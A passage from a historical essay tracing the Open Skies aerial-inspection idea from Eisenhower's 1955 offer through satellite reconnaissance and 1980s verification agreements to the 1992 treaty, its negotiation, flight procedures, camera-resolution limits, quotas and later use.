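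Eisenhower added that "new techniques, other than aircraft, are constantly being developed." He could not say that one of them, the secret Corona programme of photographic satellites, was almost ready. Corona had begun in 1958 and had a long run of failures. On 19 August 1960 an American aircraft caught a capsule of Corona film parachuting down near Hawaii. The film showed about 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights combined had photographed.

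The first satellite photographs were much less sharp than the U-2's, and analysts could not make out objects less than about 40 feet across. By the late 1960s they could see objects about six feet across. Even the early photographs changed American policy quickly. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, with more satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

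After this the United States had much less reason to ask for Soviet consent. Satellites regularly photographed the Soviet Union, including areas Moscow would have kept out of any agreed zone. The United States did not have to let Soviet aircraft fly over California in return, persuade its allies or wait for a summit. Agreed flights could still have added detail, reassured the allies and shown goodwill, but an American president could no longer say they were the only way to see the Soviet Union.

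Satellites also reduced the secrecy that the Soviet Union could preserve by refusing Open Skies. In 1955 refusal could keep the locations of its bases largely secret, but by the mid-1960s the United States could photograph them anyway. Losing this secrecy did less damage than it would have in 1955, because the Soviet Union was also acquiring more missiles and putting some in hardened silos and submarines. A map of its bases was no longer enough for an attacker to destroy its ability to retaliate.

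The Soviet Union at first tried to have satellite spying declared illegitimate, and in 1962 it proposed a UN principle against the practice. It dropped the demand in 1963, after it had begun launching its own photographic satellites. Each side now gained from leaving the other's satellites alone, and neither had to let foreigners into its territory.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union put this understanding into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the accompanying interim agreement on offensive missiles. Each country could use its national technical means to check the other's compliance, as long as it respected international law. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately hide things from them. The texts did not mention satellites, and the United States did not officially admit to photographing from them until 1978. The agreements did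 not protect flights like the U-2's, because those flights broke international law.

Negotiators could now limit whatever satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines. Mobile missiles in sheds and parts inside factories were harder to limit. When governments wanted to control those in the 1980s, they again had to discuss whether to let inspectors in.

### Practice gained elsewhere

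American aircraft carried out agreed monitoring flights over the Sinai in the 1970s. After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel separated their armies there, and the United States photographed the area to check that they were keeping to the terms. Under their second agreement, of September 1975, American aircraft normally flew every seven to ten days. Egypt, Israel and the UN commander all received the results, and any of them could ask for an earlier flight. American civilians also ran a small warning station near two mountain passes, with sensors to detect movement.

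Less than two years after fighting a war, Egypt and Israel trusted the United States to photograph their front line and show both of them the same pictures. The United States acted much like the impartial inspector that Coe and Vaynman consider possible in principle. The arrangement worked partly because the area was small and both governments wanted American support. The flights did not cover Cairo or Tel Aviv, and no country could have filled the same role between the superpowers. The Sinai flights showed that regular aerial inspection could support an agreement between enemies, but it was still unclear whether the Soviet Union would consent to it.

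In the Stockholm Document of 1986, the United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, agreed to give notice of large military exercises anywhere from the Atlantic to the Urals. They normally had to give 42 days' notice of an exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection on the ground, from the air or both, and the other state could not refuse.

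The rules were short and practical:

- The inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request.
- A team had up to four members and 48 hours to finish.
- The two states agreed on the aircraft, but the inspectors chose its route, speed and height within the area.
- They could bring their own cameras, maps and binoculars.
- No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and the host could keep sensitive sites closed.

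Americans inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. The Soviet Union had by then accepted a right to inspect its territory from the air, which it had long refused. This right was much narrower than the one Eisenhower had proposed, because it covered only a specific area where military activity raised doubts, not the whole country. But it applied to the western Soviet Union, where much of the army was.

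The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 made inspection routine. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years and watched each other do it. During that time, each could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year and keep up to 30 inspectors living outside a missile factory in the other country. The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to train inspectors, interpreters and the escorts who accompanied Soviet teams.

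The treaty showed that large numbers of foreigners could visit secret military sites under agreed rules without causing a crisis. It did not include inspection flights, so it provided no evidence about cameras or routes. Unlike Open Skies in 1955, it got rid of weapons on each side that worried the other, so Soviet officers could see what their country gained by letting the Americans in.

### Why Moscow began to accept inspectors

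Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 made the biggest difference. He needed agreements with Washington to spend less on the arms race, and Washington insisted on verification. In January 1986 he publicly accepted on-site inspection as part of a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons. That summer his government let a private group of American scientists set up earthquake sensors near its main nuclear test site. In August Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, announced at the Stockholm talks on military activities in Europe that the Soviet Union would accept inspections. It mattered that a soldier made the announcement, because the armed forces had the most secrets to protect.

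Gorbachev had accepted inspection three months before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which people often credit with this change. The accident probably strengthened the case for openness, since secrecy had made the disaster worse and embarrassed the government. Satellites and a more secure nuclear force had already made secrecy less valuable, but they can't explain the timing, because both were in place by the early 1970s and Moscow went on resisting intrusive inspection for more than a decade.

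This history supports the view that politics explains when Moscow changed its mind, but gives less support to the idea that the change happened all at once. Soviet officials had offered aerial zones in 1956 and 1957, tolerated observation by satellite from the 1960s, and promised in 1972 not to hide missiles from satellites. Each step involved a different kind of access, and there is no good evidence that one caused the next. But by 1989 Soviet officials had already considered foreign observation several times.

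### What was left by 1989

| | What existed by early 1989 | Did it come from the 1955 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A well-known phrase, kept alive in speeches and histories | Yes |
| Technical knowledge | Three decades of experience with reconnaissance aircraft and satellites | Very little; most came from intelligence work |
| Negotiating text | Western and Soviet papers from the 1950s; detailed rules in the Stockholm Document and the missile treaty | The older papers did |
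| Trained people | Inspectors and escorts in several countries | No |
| Soviet precedents | Old offers of aerial zones; actual inspections on Soviet soil since 1987 | The old offers were replies to it |

The name lasted best because nobody had to maintain it. Rostow published his book in 1982, and two years later the American Society of Photogrammetry reprinted Whitmore's paper for its fiftieth anniversary. Bell and Wier's description, "long-forgotten", is therefore too strong, at least for specialists. But by 1989 Eisenhower, Dulles, Rockefeller and Kistiakowsky were dead, Stassen was 82 and Rostow was 72.

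The old texts, though numerous, were also of limited use to anyone drafting rules for flights in 1989. The Western paper of August 1957 gave the boundaries of its zones to the degree and listed places for ground observers, but it left the installation and operation of the system to a working group of experts. Drafters could at least have taken from the outline plan of 1955 the principle that each country would fly its own aircraft with people from the host country on board. The Stockholm Document was a much better source for the number of hours' notice, the size of a team or the rights of an inspector. It was less than three years old, and the Soviet Union had already signed it.

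## How the proposal was revived and negotiated, 1989 to 1992

By 1989 Soviet leaders were letting foreign inspectors visit missile bases and army exercises, but no government was proposing flights over whole countries. President Bush proposed them that May, largely because he needed something to offer Gorbachev. Turning his proposal into a treaty took almost three years. The negotiators kept Eisenhower's principle but took most of the rules from 1980s agreements or worked them out themselves.

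### The search for an initiative

When Bush took office in January 1989, Gorbachev was winning over the West European public. Many West Germans wanted to get rid of NATO's short-range nuclear weapons, which would have exploded on German soil. Canada's foreign minister, Joe Clark, warned the Americans that the West was losing the public relations war there. NATO was also approaching its fortieth anniversary and, according to the 2016 review of Jones's book, badly wanted something to earn it public goodwill.

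John Noble, who ran arms control at the Canadian foreign ministry, gives an insider's account of what happened next in *Canada's Role in German Unification* (Noble, 2020). In February 1989 Bush visited Ottawa and asked Prime Minister Brian Mulroney for advice on East-West relations. Noble's verification specialists and colleagues from the defence department immediately began looking for ideas and settled on a new Open Skies plan that would include both alliances. They answered the obvious objection, that satellites had made the flights unnecessary, by pointing out that clouds blocked a satellite's cameras but an aircraft could fly below them or use radar.

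Noble took the idea to Washington in early April and found it was "like pushing on an open door." Mulroney raised it with Bush at the White House on 4 May (date from the American Presidency Project's *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With Reporters Following a Luncheon*, 1989). He warned that if Bush did not make the proposal, Gorbachev might.

American officials had the same worry about other subjects. The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989* quotes a memo on the division of Germany that Robert Zoellick, an adviser to Secretary of State James Baker, wrote later that month. Zoellick thought the real question was "whether Gorbachev will grab it first". One of his suggestions was to hold the 2000 Olympics in Berlin, and Open Skies was a fairly substantial proposal by comparison.

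Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, disliked the proposal. In *A World Transformed*, the memoir he wrote with Bush, he recalls that it "smacked of gimmickry". He feared people would think the administration had run out of ideas and had to go back 30 years for one, when satellites could already do the job. By his own account, he lost the argument because he couldn't think of anything better. Bush agreed that the idea was "old hat" but called it a "no-lose proposition", because Gorbachev would find it hard to refuse after promising openness.

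Pál Dunay and Hartwig Spitzer give the Americans more of the credit in *Open Skies* (2004), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. They write that the National Security Council's staff were already reviewing possible arms control initiatives, including Open Skies, which was at first considered as a deal between the two superpowers. They credit Mulroney with pointing out the value of including the allies. The two accounts are compatible, since an idea already under review would explain the American receptiveness that Noble describes. Noble also had a reason to stress Canada's part, and after 31 years he misremembered the gap between the meeting with Mulroney and Bush's speech as three days instead of eight.

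In both accounts, officials wanted a bold gesture and some of them remembered Eisenhower's. Neither account describes anyone looking up a study from the 1950s. This is roughly what we would expect if the politics view were right. It still leaves a small role for the 1955 offer, because an idea everyone recognised was available in the few weeks when the president needed one. Canada was also prepared in a more ordinary way, because it already employed verification specialists who could turn a request for ideas into a White House briefing in about two months.

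### What Bush offered

On 12 May Bush told graduating students at Texas A&M University that he had completed a review of relations with the Soviet Union. Much of the speech was sceptical. According to the Los Angeles Times, he called on Moscow to free Eastern Europe, allow banned books and newspapers, and disown governments such as Libya's. He said Soviet foreign policy had been almost seasonal, "warmth before cold, thaw before freeze".

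He then proposed exploring Eisenhower's idea again, but on "a broader, more intrusive, and radical basis" (quoted in Bell and Wier). Bush made two changes. He hoped to include the allies on both sides, and he wanted the talks kept separate from other arms control negotiations. Separating the talks mattered because negotiations on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which would limit tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, had opened two months earlier. If Open Skies had been part of them, it would have had to wait for agreement on the weapons.

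Including the allies also largely fixed one of the clearest faults in Eisenhower's offer. Bulganin had complained in 1955 that the flights would not cover American bases abroad. Under Bush's proposal, Soviet aircraft could photograph American bases in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Turkey, because those countries would be members. There is no sign that Bush had this complaint in mind.

Bush still treated the proposal as a test of the Soviets, saying that their willingness to accept the flights "would reveal their commitment to change." The Quantico panel had recommended inspection for much the same reason.

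Like Eisenhower, he also spoke before anyone had worked out the details. Dunay and Spitzer write that the American initiative was little more than the speech itself, and that the NATO allies had no warning of it. At their summit at the end of May, the allies called it important and promised "careful study and wide-ranging consultations". Noble remembers this as a unanimous endorsement, but Dunay and Spitzer reasonably detect some annoyance in it.

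### Preparing for the talks

American officials worried most about exposing their own country. Soviet inspectors already visited a few American sites under the missile treaty of 1987, but nobody had a right to fly over the rest. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough notice, would not put secret programmes at unacceptable risk. By August the government had settled on a moderately intrusive plan.

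Noble meanwhile toured Budapest, Prague, Warsaw and Moscow. The Hungarians were keen because taking part would show their independence from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials were the most sceptical and wondered why they were hearing about an American proposal from Canadians. But by late summer Baker and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, had agreed to attend the opening of talks, which Canada offered to host.

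Shevardnadze was closer to accepting Open Skies than Gromyko or Zorin would have been. In March, two months before Bush's speech, he had said that the Soviet Union would consider any form of inspection in the CFE talks, including aerial observation, if it was reciprocal. The Soviet foreign minister therefore already accepted aerial inspection in principle, but Bush still had to persuade the Soviet government to accept it over the whole country, which was much harder.

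The allies spent the autumn agreeing on a common position, which NATO (1989) published in December. According to Noble, the Canadians supplied the draft. France and the United States disagreed about whether the talks should be between alliances or individual states. The French argued that Moscow's more western-leaning allies might rather fly over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. The Americans still thought mainly about their own dealings with Moscow, and the compromise mostly followed their view.

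This document answered most of the questions Eisenhower's speech had left open. The observing country would use its own unarmed aircraft and give 16 hours' notice of its arrival. After the crew filed a flight plan, the host country would have 24 hours to check the route and search the aircraft for banned equipment, and its monitors would then join the flight. The aircraft could not loiter over one place, and even the smallest country would have to accept a flight every three months.

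NATO devoted only one sentence of its introduction to the 1950s, blaming the earlier failure on the "unfavourable international political climate". It said success was now likely because of the advances made in the Stockholm Document and the missile treaty. The governments reviving the idea therefore also attributed the delay to politics.

From 4 to 6 January 1990, five weeks before the two alliances met for the conference, Canada and Hungary ran a joint demonstration. An unarmed Canadian military aircraft flew over Hungary, and Czechoslovakia let it cross its territory on the way there and back. The flight gave supporters a practical example to cite, but it did not show whether Moscow would agree, since Hungary was already in favour. Canada also commissioned technical papers on aerial reconnaissance and gave them to all the participants.

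### Ottawa and Budapest

The foreign ministers of the 23 NATO and Warsaw Pact states met in Ottawa on 12 February 1990. The Berlin Wall had fallen three months earlier, and most of them had more important concerns than Open Skies. On the second day, the two German states and the four powers that had occupied Germany after the war announced talks on reunification. Several NATO ministers were furious at being left out. By Noble's account, Baker turned on him and asked, "and you wanted this meeting"?

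The Warsaw Pact was also breaking up in public. The Soviet delegation had spent a month making concessions to its allies to reach a common position. It presented that position in Ottawa, then returned to its own earlier position on several disputed points. Noble recalls that every Pact minister, except perhaps the Bulgarian, distanced himself from the Soviets.

The Canadian group Science for Peace reported that the delegates agreed that there should be few restrictions on the flights, that smaller countries should get a fair share of the flights, and that the sensors should work at night and in bad weather. They also left open a Soviet suggestion to extend the idea to the sea and space. But after two weeks they still disagreed on every major issue, and only the working group on legal formalities had results to report.

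The negotiators tried again in Budapest from 23 April to 10 May. Organisers had asked the foreign ministers to keep 11 and 12 May free for a signing ceremony, a year after Bush's speech, but no treaty was ready. The Soviets accepted radar on the aircraft, provided it produced only coarse images. The Americans became less attached to a deal between alliances because the East Europeans were clearly no longer following Moscow. William Waldegrave, minister of state at the British Foreign Office, told Parliament in June that his government was disappointed and hoped the Soviet Union would soon show that it was "willing to negotiate constructively" (Hansard, 1990).

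Jones spreads the blame more evenly. He holds both the Soviet military and the American intelligence agencies, which were still trying to keep the best sensors for themselves, responsible for both failures. Noble lists him among the officials who drafted NATO's position, which makes his criticism of the American side more convincing than it would be from a Soviet source.

### The deadlock

The next progress came outside the conference, in talks between Baker and Shevardnadze. In August 1990 they agreed that the sensors should work in all weather, which in practice meant including radar. According to Dunay and Spitzer, Baker and Shevardnadze reached the central bargain in early October in the Siberian city of Irkutsk. Under it, the Soviet Union would open all its territory and could insist on supplying the aircraft itself. The Soviet military still held out for most of another year.

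The United States and Canada meanwhile tried to add aerial inspection to the CFE treaty because they thought it could replace a quarter or more of the ground inspections. Germany and Britain doubted it was wise to raise such a difficult subject so late. NATO presented a draft in June, and the Warsaw Pact replied in August without saying whose aircraft or which sensors to use. The negotiators gave up and signed the CFE treaty in November with only a promise to return to aerial inspection.

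Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, where the treaty's inspectors could not go. This gave other countries a new reason to want flights over Siberia. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to say where the weapons were, but only countries with satellites could check. An Open Skies treaty would let the others look too.

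NATO also softened its terms on aircraft ownership, sensor performance and the sharing of pictures, three of the points that had stalled the talks. It did so partly because the allies feared the Soviet Union less and could see that their failed attempt to put aerial inspection into the CFE treaty had left a gap.

In May 1991 Hungary and Romania signed a bilateral Open Skies agreement, the first to put the idea into practice. The two neighbours had long quarrelled over the Hungarian minority in Romania, and both had taken part in the Open Skies conferences in Ottawa and Budapest. They reached their agreement while the superpowers were still deadlocked. This made it harder to argue that countries with reason to distrust each other could not settle the details, but it did not prove that the larger treaty would work, because the agreement involved smaller countries and fewer secrets.

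### From the coup to Helsinki

That summer Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote to his Soviet counterpart to propose new talks. He wrote on behalf of the Western European Union, a defence organisation that Moscow found easier to deal with than NATO. He had also earned some trust there during the negotiations on German reunification. Even so, Dunay and Spitzer think the remaining differences were too wide for skilful diplomacy to close. The failure of the August coup changed the situation by removing the treaty's opponents.

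When delegates met in Vienna in early September, the Soviet team had no new instructions, but it was so sure these would arrive that it discussed compromises. It also did not object to finishing by March 1992. The delegates returned in November and had drafted about a third of the text by Christmas.

Then the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia took its seat, but Belarus and Ukraine lay between Russia and much of Europe, so leaving them out would have left a large gap in the territory the treaty covered. They did not yet belong to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, and one country objected to admitting them until they did. The Canadian chairman suspended the formal session and continued the talks informally until they joined the Conference in January 1992. Turkey wanted to keep Cyprus out, and the neutral countries wanted to join now that one of the two alliances no longer existed.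 The negotiators dealt with both matters by writing rules that let countries apply later and let any existing member block an application.

Twenty-four states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. The White House statement from that day credits Bush's proposal of May 1989 and does not mention Eisenhower (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992).

The last months went quickly partly because the delegates could use work they had done while Moscow was still refusing. NATO's position was two years old, Western governments had written a draft treaty for Budapest, and most delegates knew the arguments well. This is the clearest support for the preparation view in the history of Open Skies, but the interval was under two years and many of the same people were still there. Preparation also had a drawback. Dunay and Spitzer note that NATO's members had found it so hard to agree on their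 position in 1989 that they were reluctant to change it afterwards.

The negotiators had not finished some of the work by the deadline. They had limited how sharp the pictures could be but could not agree on how to check that a camera met the limits, so they handed the problem to a commission. Jones regards such postponements as a weakness, though he accepts that the talks might otherwise have dragged on. Experts could have worked on camera checks years earlier, without knowing who would sign the treaty or when.

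### How the disputes came out

In the table, the host is the country that the aircraft flies over.

| Dispute | NATO's early position | Soviet early position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aircraft? | The observing country uses its own | The host may supply it, so that nobody can hide sensors on board | The host may supply it, but must fit every permitted sensor |
| Which sensors? | Almost anything except equipment for intercepting signals | Cameras and a coarse radar | Cameras, video, infrared scanners and radar, all with limits on sharpness |
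| Which areas may a host close? | Only airspace that is dangerous to fly in | Also areas that it closes for national security | Only airspace that it closes for safety, under international aviation rules |
| Who sees the pictures? | The observing country, which may share them with its allies | Every member equally | Any member that pays for a copy |
| What about bases in countries outside the treaty? | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

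The last dispute was over overseas bases, the subject of Bulganin's earlier objection. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover bases such as the American ones in the Philippines. The United States refused, and the host countries might well have refused too. Moscow dropped the demand late in the talks.

Flight numbers were hard to agree on because almost every country wanted to fly over the Soviet Union. NATO had proposed quotas based on a country's size, with several flights a month over the largest, and a ban on flights over one's own allies. In Budapest it became clear that the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies also wanted mainly to fly over it, as France had predicted, but NATO's ban would have stopped them. The two sides came closer on numbers but did not agree. By the time they did, the Pact had dissolved and the ban had been dropped. The treaty fixed how many flights each country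 had to accept, and the members bargained over who would make them.

Moscow made its largest concessions on closed areas. It had demanded the right to exclude places on security grounds, which not even its allies supported, and had wanted aircraft to stay above 10,000 metres over cities, nuclear power stations and chemical plants. In return, it got several protections against the flights mainly serving intelligence services, which had been Khrushchev's complaint in 1955. It could supply the aircraft itself, the cameras would be good enough to identify a tank but not to study it closely, and it could obtain any pictures the Americans took.

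These protections are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the politics view. Russia still insisted on the right to supply the aircraft after the coup, when its government wanted a treaty, and Dunay and Spitzer consider that right decisive in winning over the Soviet military. The treaty's design therefore mattered even when leaders were willing. But a sensible design was not enough without willing leaders, because the main bargain had been available since Irkutsk and the generals had blocked it. Jones goes further and concludes that only political leaders can overcome such resistance, and the talks provide good evidence for this on both sides.

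### What the treaty owed to 1955

| Feature | Offer of 1955 | Treaty of 1992 | Where the treaty's version came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The whole of both countries | The whole of every member | The 1955 offer |
| Military blueprints | Exchanged | Left out | Other agreements covered the exchange of military data |
| Members | United States and Soviet Union | Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact | Canadian and American officials in 1989 |
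| Host's people on board | Yes, in the outline plan of August 1955 | Yes | The same rule was in the Stockholm Document |
| Number of flights | No limit | Yearly quotas | Stockholm had a yearly limit; the negotiators set the new figures |
| Notice and timetable | Not specified | Fixed in hours and days | Inspection rules of the 1980s and the CFE treaty |
| Aircraft | The observing country's, in the outline plan | Either country's | The bargain at Irkutsk, over a demand the Soviets had made in Stockholm |
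| Sensors | No limit on photography | An agreed list with limits on sharpness | Invented during the talks, with one possible exception |
| Pictures | Each side takes its own home | Available to all members | A Soviet demand during the talks |

The possible exception is the 30-centimetre limit on camera resolution. At talks in Vienna in 1984 and 1985 on reducing troops in Central Europe, negotiators had considered the same figure suitable for aerial inspection. If the Open Skies negotiators borrowed it, they were using work from talks that never led to a treaty. The evidence is thin, because Dunay and Spitzer learned of it privately from a Swedish officer and do not show how the figure got from one conference to the other.

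The technical work of the late 1950s left even less trace. Doolittle's task force had studied how to fit inspection flights into ordinary air traffic, and the negotiators of 1992 had to solve the same problem. They relied on the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization and their own bargaining. Someone may have consulted the old studies, but neither Noble's account nor Dunay and Spitzer's suggests it.

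The treaty kept Eisenhower's principle, repeated by Bush, that the whole of the Soviet Union and the United States should be open to observation from the air. The agreements of the 1980s allowed inspection only of particular sites or exercises, and both the Stockholm Document and the CFE treaty stopped at the Urals. A plan that grew only out of European arms control would probably have left out Siberia and North America. Moscow might then have had less reason to accept it, because its strategists attached great value to flying over the United States.

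### Would there have been a treaty without the 1955 offer?

Even without Bush's proposal, some form of aerial inspection in Europe would probably have come about. France had suggested an aerial or satellite surveillance system for Europe as early as 1978. The Stockholm Document already allowed aerial inspection, Shevardnadze had accepted it for the CFE talks before Bush spoke, and NATO proposed a scheme in 1990. Hungary would still have wanted to show its independence, and other countries without satellites would still have wanted pictures.

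A separate treaty covering the area from Vancouver to Vladivostok is less certain. The attempt to put aerial inspection into the CFE treaty failed, so general interest in it was not enough to produce an agreement. But that failure is not a fair test, because the Open Skies talks were already under way and gave governments another place to address the problem. Without those talks, the CFE negotiators might have tried harder.

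How much Eisenhower's offer contributed to the treaty depends on what Bush would have said in Texas without it. Canada's verification specialists knew about the Stockholm rules and the limits of satellites, so they might have thought of mutual flights themselves. But Scowcroft had no better suggestion, and the White House might equally have chosen something unrelated, like Zoellick's Olympics idea. Eisenhower's offer probably made this particular treaty more likely and gave it its unusual scope, but a speech would probably have been enough for that. Nothing in the treaty clearly depended on Stassen's volumes or the other studies.

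Archival records could settle some of this. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library holds Open Skies files from Arnold Kanter, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff. The library's folder list includes files from November and December 1989, which could show whether officials used old studies when they prepared for Ottawa. But Kanter took that job only in November, so his files may reveal little about where the revival came from. To trace its origin, researchers would need to find the council staff's review from early 1989 and the briefings that Noble's unit wrote between February and April.

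If those papers cite Doolittle's findings or the zones of 1957, the preparation view has a stronger case than the published accounts give it. If they mention only Eisenhower's speech, the revival relied on the proposal's name and principle rather than on the earlier preparation. Russian military files might also show whether the officers who resisted in 1990 had studied the earlier Soviet offers or had started from the rules they accepted in Stockholm.

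## How the treaty worked, and whether it came too late to matter

The negotiators turned Eisenhower's two-sentence offer into more than 100 pages of rules, covering everything from the number of flights to who develops the film. By the time the flights began in 2002, they were much more useful to members without spy satellites than to the United States.

### One flight, from notice to pictures

Canada and Hungary keep the treaty's official papers, and the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) gives its text. In the table, the observer is the country making the flight and the host is the country being flown over.

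| Stage | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 72 hours before arrival | The observer tells the host and all other members that it is coming, and gives the names of its crew, the type of aircraft and the rough distance |
| Reply | Within 24 hours of the notice | The host confirms, and says whether it will supply the aircraft itself |
| Mission plan | At least 24 hours before the flight | The observer hands over its exact route, and the host has four hours to accept it or propose changes |
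| Inspection | Ends at least four hours before the flight | The host's inspectors check the aircraft and its sensors |
| Flight | Finished within 96 hours of arrival | The host's monitors ride along |
| Report | Within seven days of the observer's departure | The observer sends every member a report |

The host country gets three days' notice of the aircraft's arrival, but it may learn the route only a day before the flight. A day is enough time to move a secret prototype into a shed, but not to hide an armoured division.

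The aircraft arrives with covers over its sensors that nobody can open from inside, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way in. Inspectors then search the whole aircraft and, according to Bell and Wier, nearly take it apart. Among other things, they look for equipment that records radio signals, which the treaty bans.

The observer may photograph any point in the country. If the route crosses dangerous airspace, such as a firing range, the host has to explain the danger and then stop the firing or suggest another height, route or time. The aircraft may not circle over one place. If the two sides cannot agree on the route within eight hours, the observer can go home without using up one of its flights.

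Two monitors and an interpreter from the host country fly with the crew, along with one more monitor for each sensor operator's station. The crew may not transmit pictures during the flight. Afterwards both sides watch the film being sealed, and the side that develops it must let two officials from the other side watch. The host can have a copy, and any other member can order one. Since the observing country and the host hold copies from the same roll, neither can easily accuse the other of doctoring a picture.

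The host may also insist on supplying the aircraft, an arrangement diplomats call the taxi option, while the observers choose the route and ride as passengers. This guards against hidden equipment, but a host could cheat by providing poor cameras. The host must therefore fit every permitted kind of sensor at the full permitted sharpness, and the observers inspect the sensors before the flight. These requirements took full effect only after 2005. Until then, a host could supply only one panoramic camera or a pair of ordinary ones.

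### The limit of 30 centimetres

The treaty limits photographs to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, which means that two objects must be at least that far apart to appear separate. A tank about 3.5 metres wide is nearly 12 times that distance across. Bell and Wier explain that the cameras needed to be only good enough to tell a tank from a truck. The treaty limits radar to a resolution of three metres, at which a tank appears as little more than a blob.

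A camera sees less detail the higher it flies:

ground resolution = height × (smallest gap the film can record ÷ focal length of the lens)

A hypothetical camera has a focal length of 150 millimetres and film that can separate marks 0.025 millimetres apart. From an altitude of 1,800 metres, its pictures have a scale of 1:12,000 (1,800 divided by 0.15), so a gap of 0.025 millimetres on the film corresponds to 300 millimetres on the ground, exactly the treaty's limit.

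| Height | Ground resolution | Width of ground in the picture | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 metres | 15 cm | 1.4 km | No |
| 1,800 metres | 30 cm | 2.8 km | Yes, the minimum height |
| 3,600 metres | 60 cm | 5.5 km | Yes |
| 5,400 metres | 90 cm | 8.3 km | Yes |

Members find the minimum height for a camera by photographing test targets on the ground. Monitors can then check the limit during a flight by watching the aircraft's height, so they don't need to understand the camera.

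The rule also makes a better lens much less useful. With a lens twice as long, the same camera would have to stay above 3,600 metres and would show no more detail. The plane would also be less able to fly under cloud, an ability the Canadians had given as a reason for using aircraft.

### Who could fly over whom

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year, and an active quota, the number it may make. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the treaty's meetings in Vienna, says the quotas reflect a country's area, population and military, strategic and economic importance. According to the OSCE, members negotiate every autumn over who will fly where.

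The United States had a passive quota of 42 flights a year. Until the end of 2005, only three-quarters of each quota was binding, rounded down to a whole number, so it had to accept up to 31. The last column gives the number of flights that the negotiators assigned in the treaty's first distribution.

| Country flown over | Full passive quota | Binding at first | Flights assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
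| United States | 42 | 31 | 4 |
| Russia and Belarus, as one group | 42 | 31 | 28 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Germany | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Most of the American quota of 42 observation flights went unused. Only Russia and Belarus had asked to fly over the United States, and in 2005 they requested just two flights. By contrast, nearly all members wanted to observe Russia and Ukraine.

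The United States could make eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which could make only four over the United States. But Russia and Belarus could also make 22 flights over American allies, several of which had American bases. The whole exchange was therefore close to even, with 28 flights for the United States and its allies and 26 for Russia and Belarus.

### The ten-year wait

The treaty took nine years and nine months to enter into force. It needed 20 ratifications, including those of Canada, Hungary and every state with a quota of eight or more. Eleven countries could therefore each hold up all the others. The rule made sense, since few members would have wanted to open their territory while Russia stayed closed, but it meant that the timing depended on whichever of the eleven ratified last. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1993 with no opposing votes, and the United States then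 waited more than eight years for Russia and Belarus.

Officials used some of that time well. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, where members settle disputes and technical questions, has been in session since the signing, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. American crews flew more than 70 trial flights with other countries, starting in 1993. By the first official flights in August 2002, the members had a way to check camera resolution, a question the negotiators had left unsettled.

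But the equipment was ageing. The treaty called for black and white film and magnetic tape, which were ordinary in 1992. By 2002 photographers were switching to digital cameras, which treaty members could adopt only if no other member objected.

### The flights and what they were good for

The members completed their thousandth flight in 2013, according to the U.S. Department of State's *1,000 Observation Flights Under the Treaty on Open Skies* (2013). Nearly all of the 1,426 flights that Bell and Wier counted took place by the end of 2017, at an average of about 89 a year. The United States and its allies made more than 500 flights over Russia.

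The treaty's flights could not keep watch on a country as large as Russia. A flight from the airfield near Moscow could cover 5,000 kilometres, and its cameras could reach 50 kilometres to each side. Photographing that whole strip would cover about 3 percent of the country. The film in the first successful Corona satellite capsule, in 1960, had covered more than eight times as much. The treaty's flights were better suited to examining a few places that someone already had a reason to look at.

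They had such a reason in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and massed troops near the Ukrainian border. An American official told Congress that year that the United States and its allies had used more than ten flights to photograph thousands of square miles of Ukraine and Russia. They could share these pictures around Europe at once, but would have had to declassify satellite pictures first. Bell and Wier add that many people distrusted American intelligence after its false claims about Iraq, so it helped to have pictures that Russia could obtain too.

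In December 2018, after Russian forces attacked Ukrainian ships near the Sea of Azov, the United States and Ukraine arranged a special flight over Ukraine. The flight was at least partly a show of support, since it went over Ukrainian rather than Russian territory.

The 2014 pictures were useful in diplomacy, but there is no sign that they changed what Russia did. Russia went ahead even though it knew others could photograph its troops.

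### Were the flights redundant?

Critics in Washington argued that American satellites took equal or better pictures, and that allies could use American intelligence or buy commercial satellite images. Bell and Wier, who report this argument in order to answer it, trace it to a 2016 letter to President Obama from three senior House Republicans.

For the United States, the critics were largely right. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), most analysts expected from the start that the treaty would give Washington little new information. Senators also knew this in 1993, and approved the treaty largely because the European allies valued it.

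Bell and Wier reply that an aircraft gives the host much less warning than a satellite, but their figure of 24 hours is too low. It leaves out the earlier notice of arrival, which gives the host about four days to tidy up the places it most wants to hide. The real advantage over a satellite is that the host doesn't know until the last day which places the aircraft will fly over.

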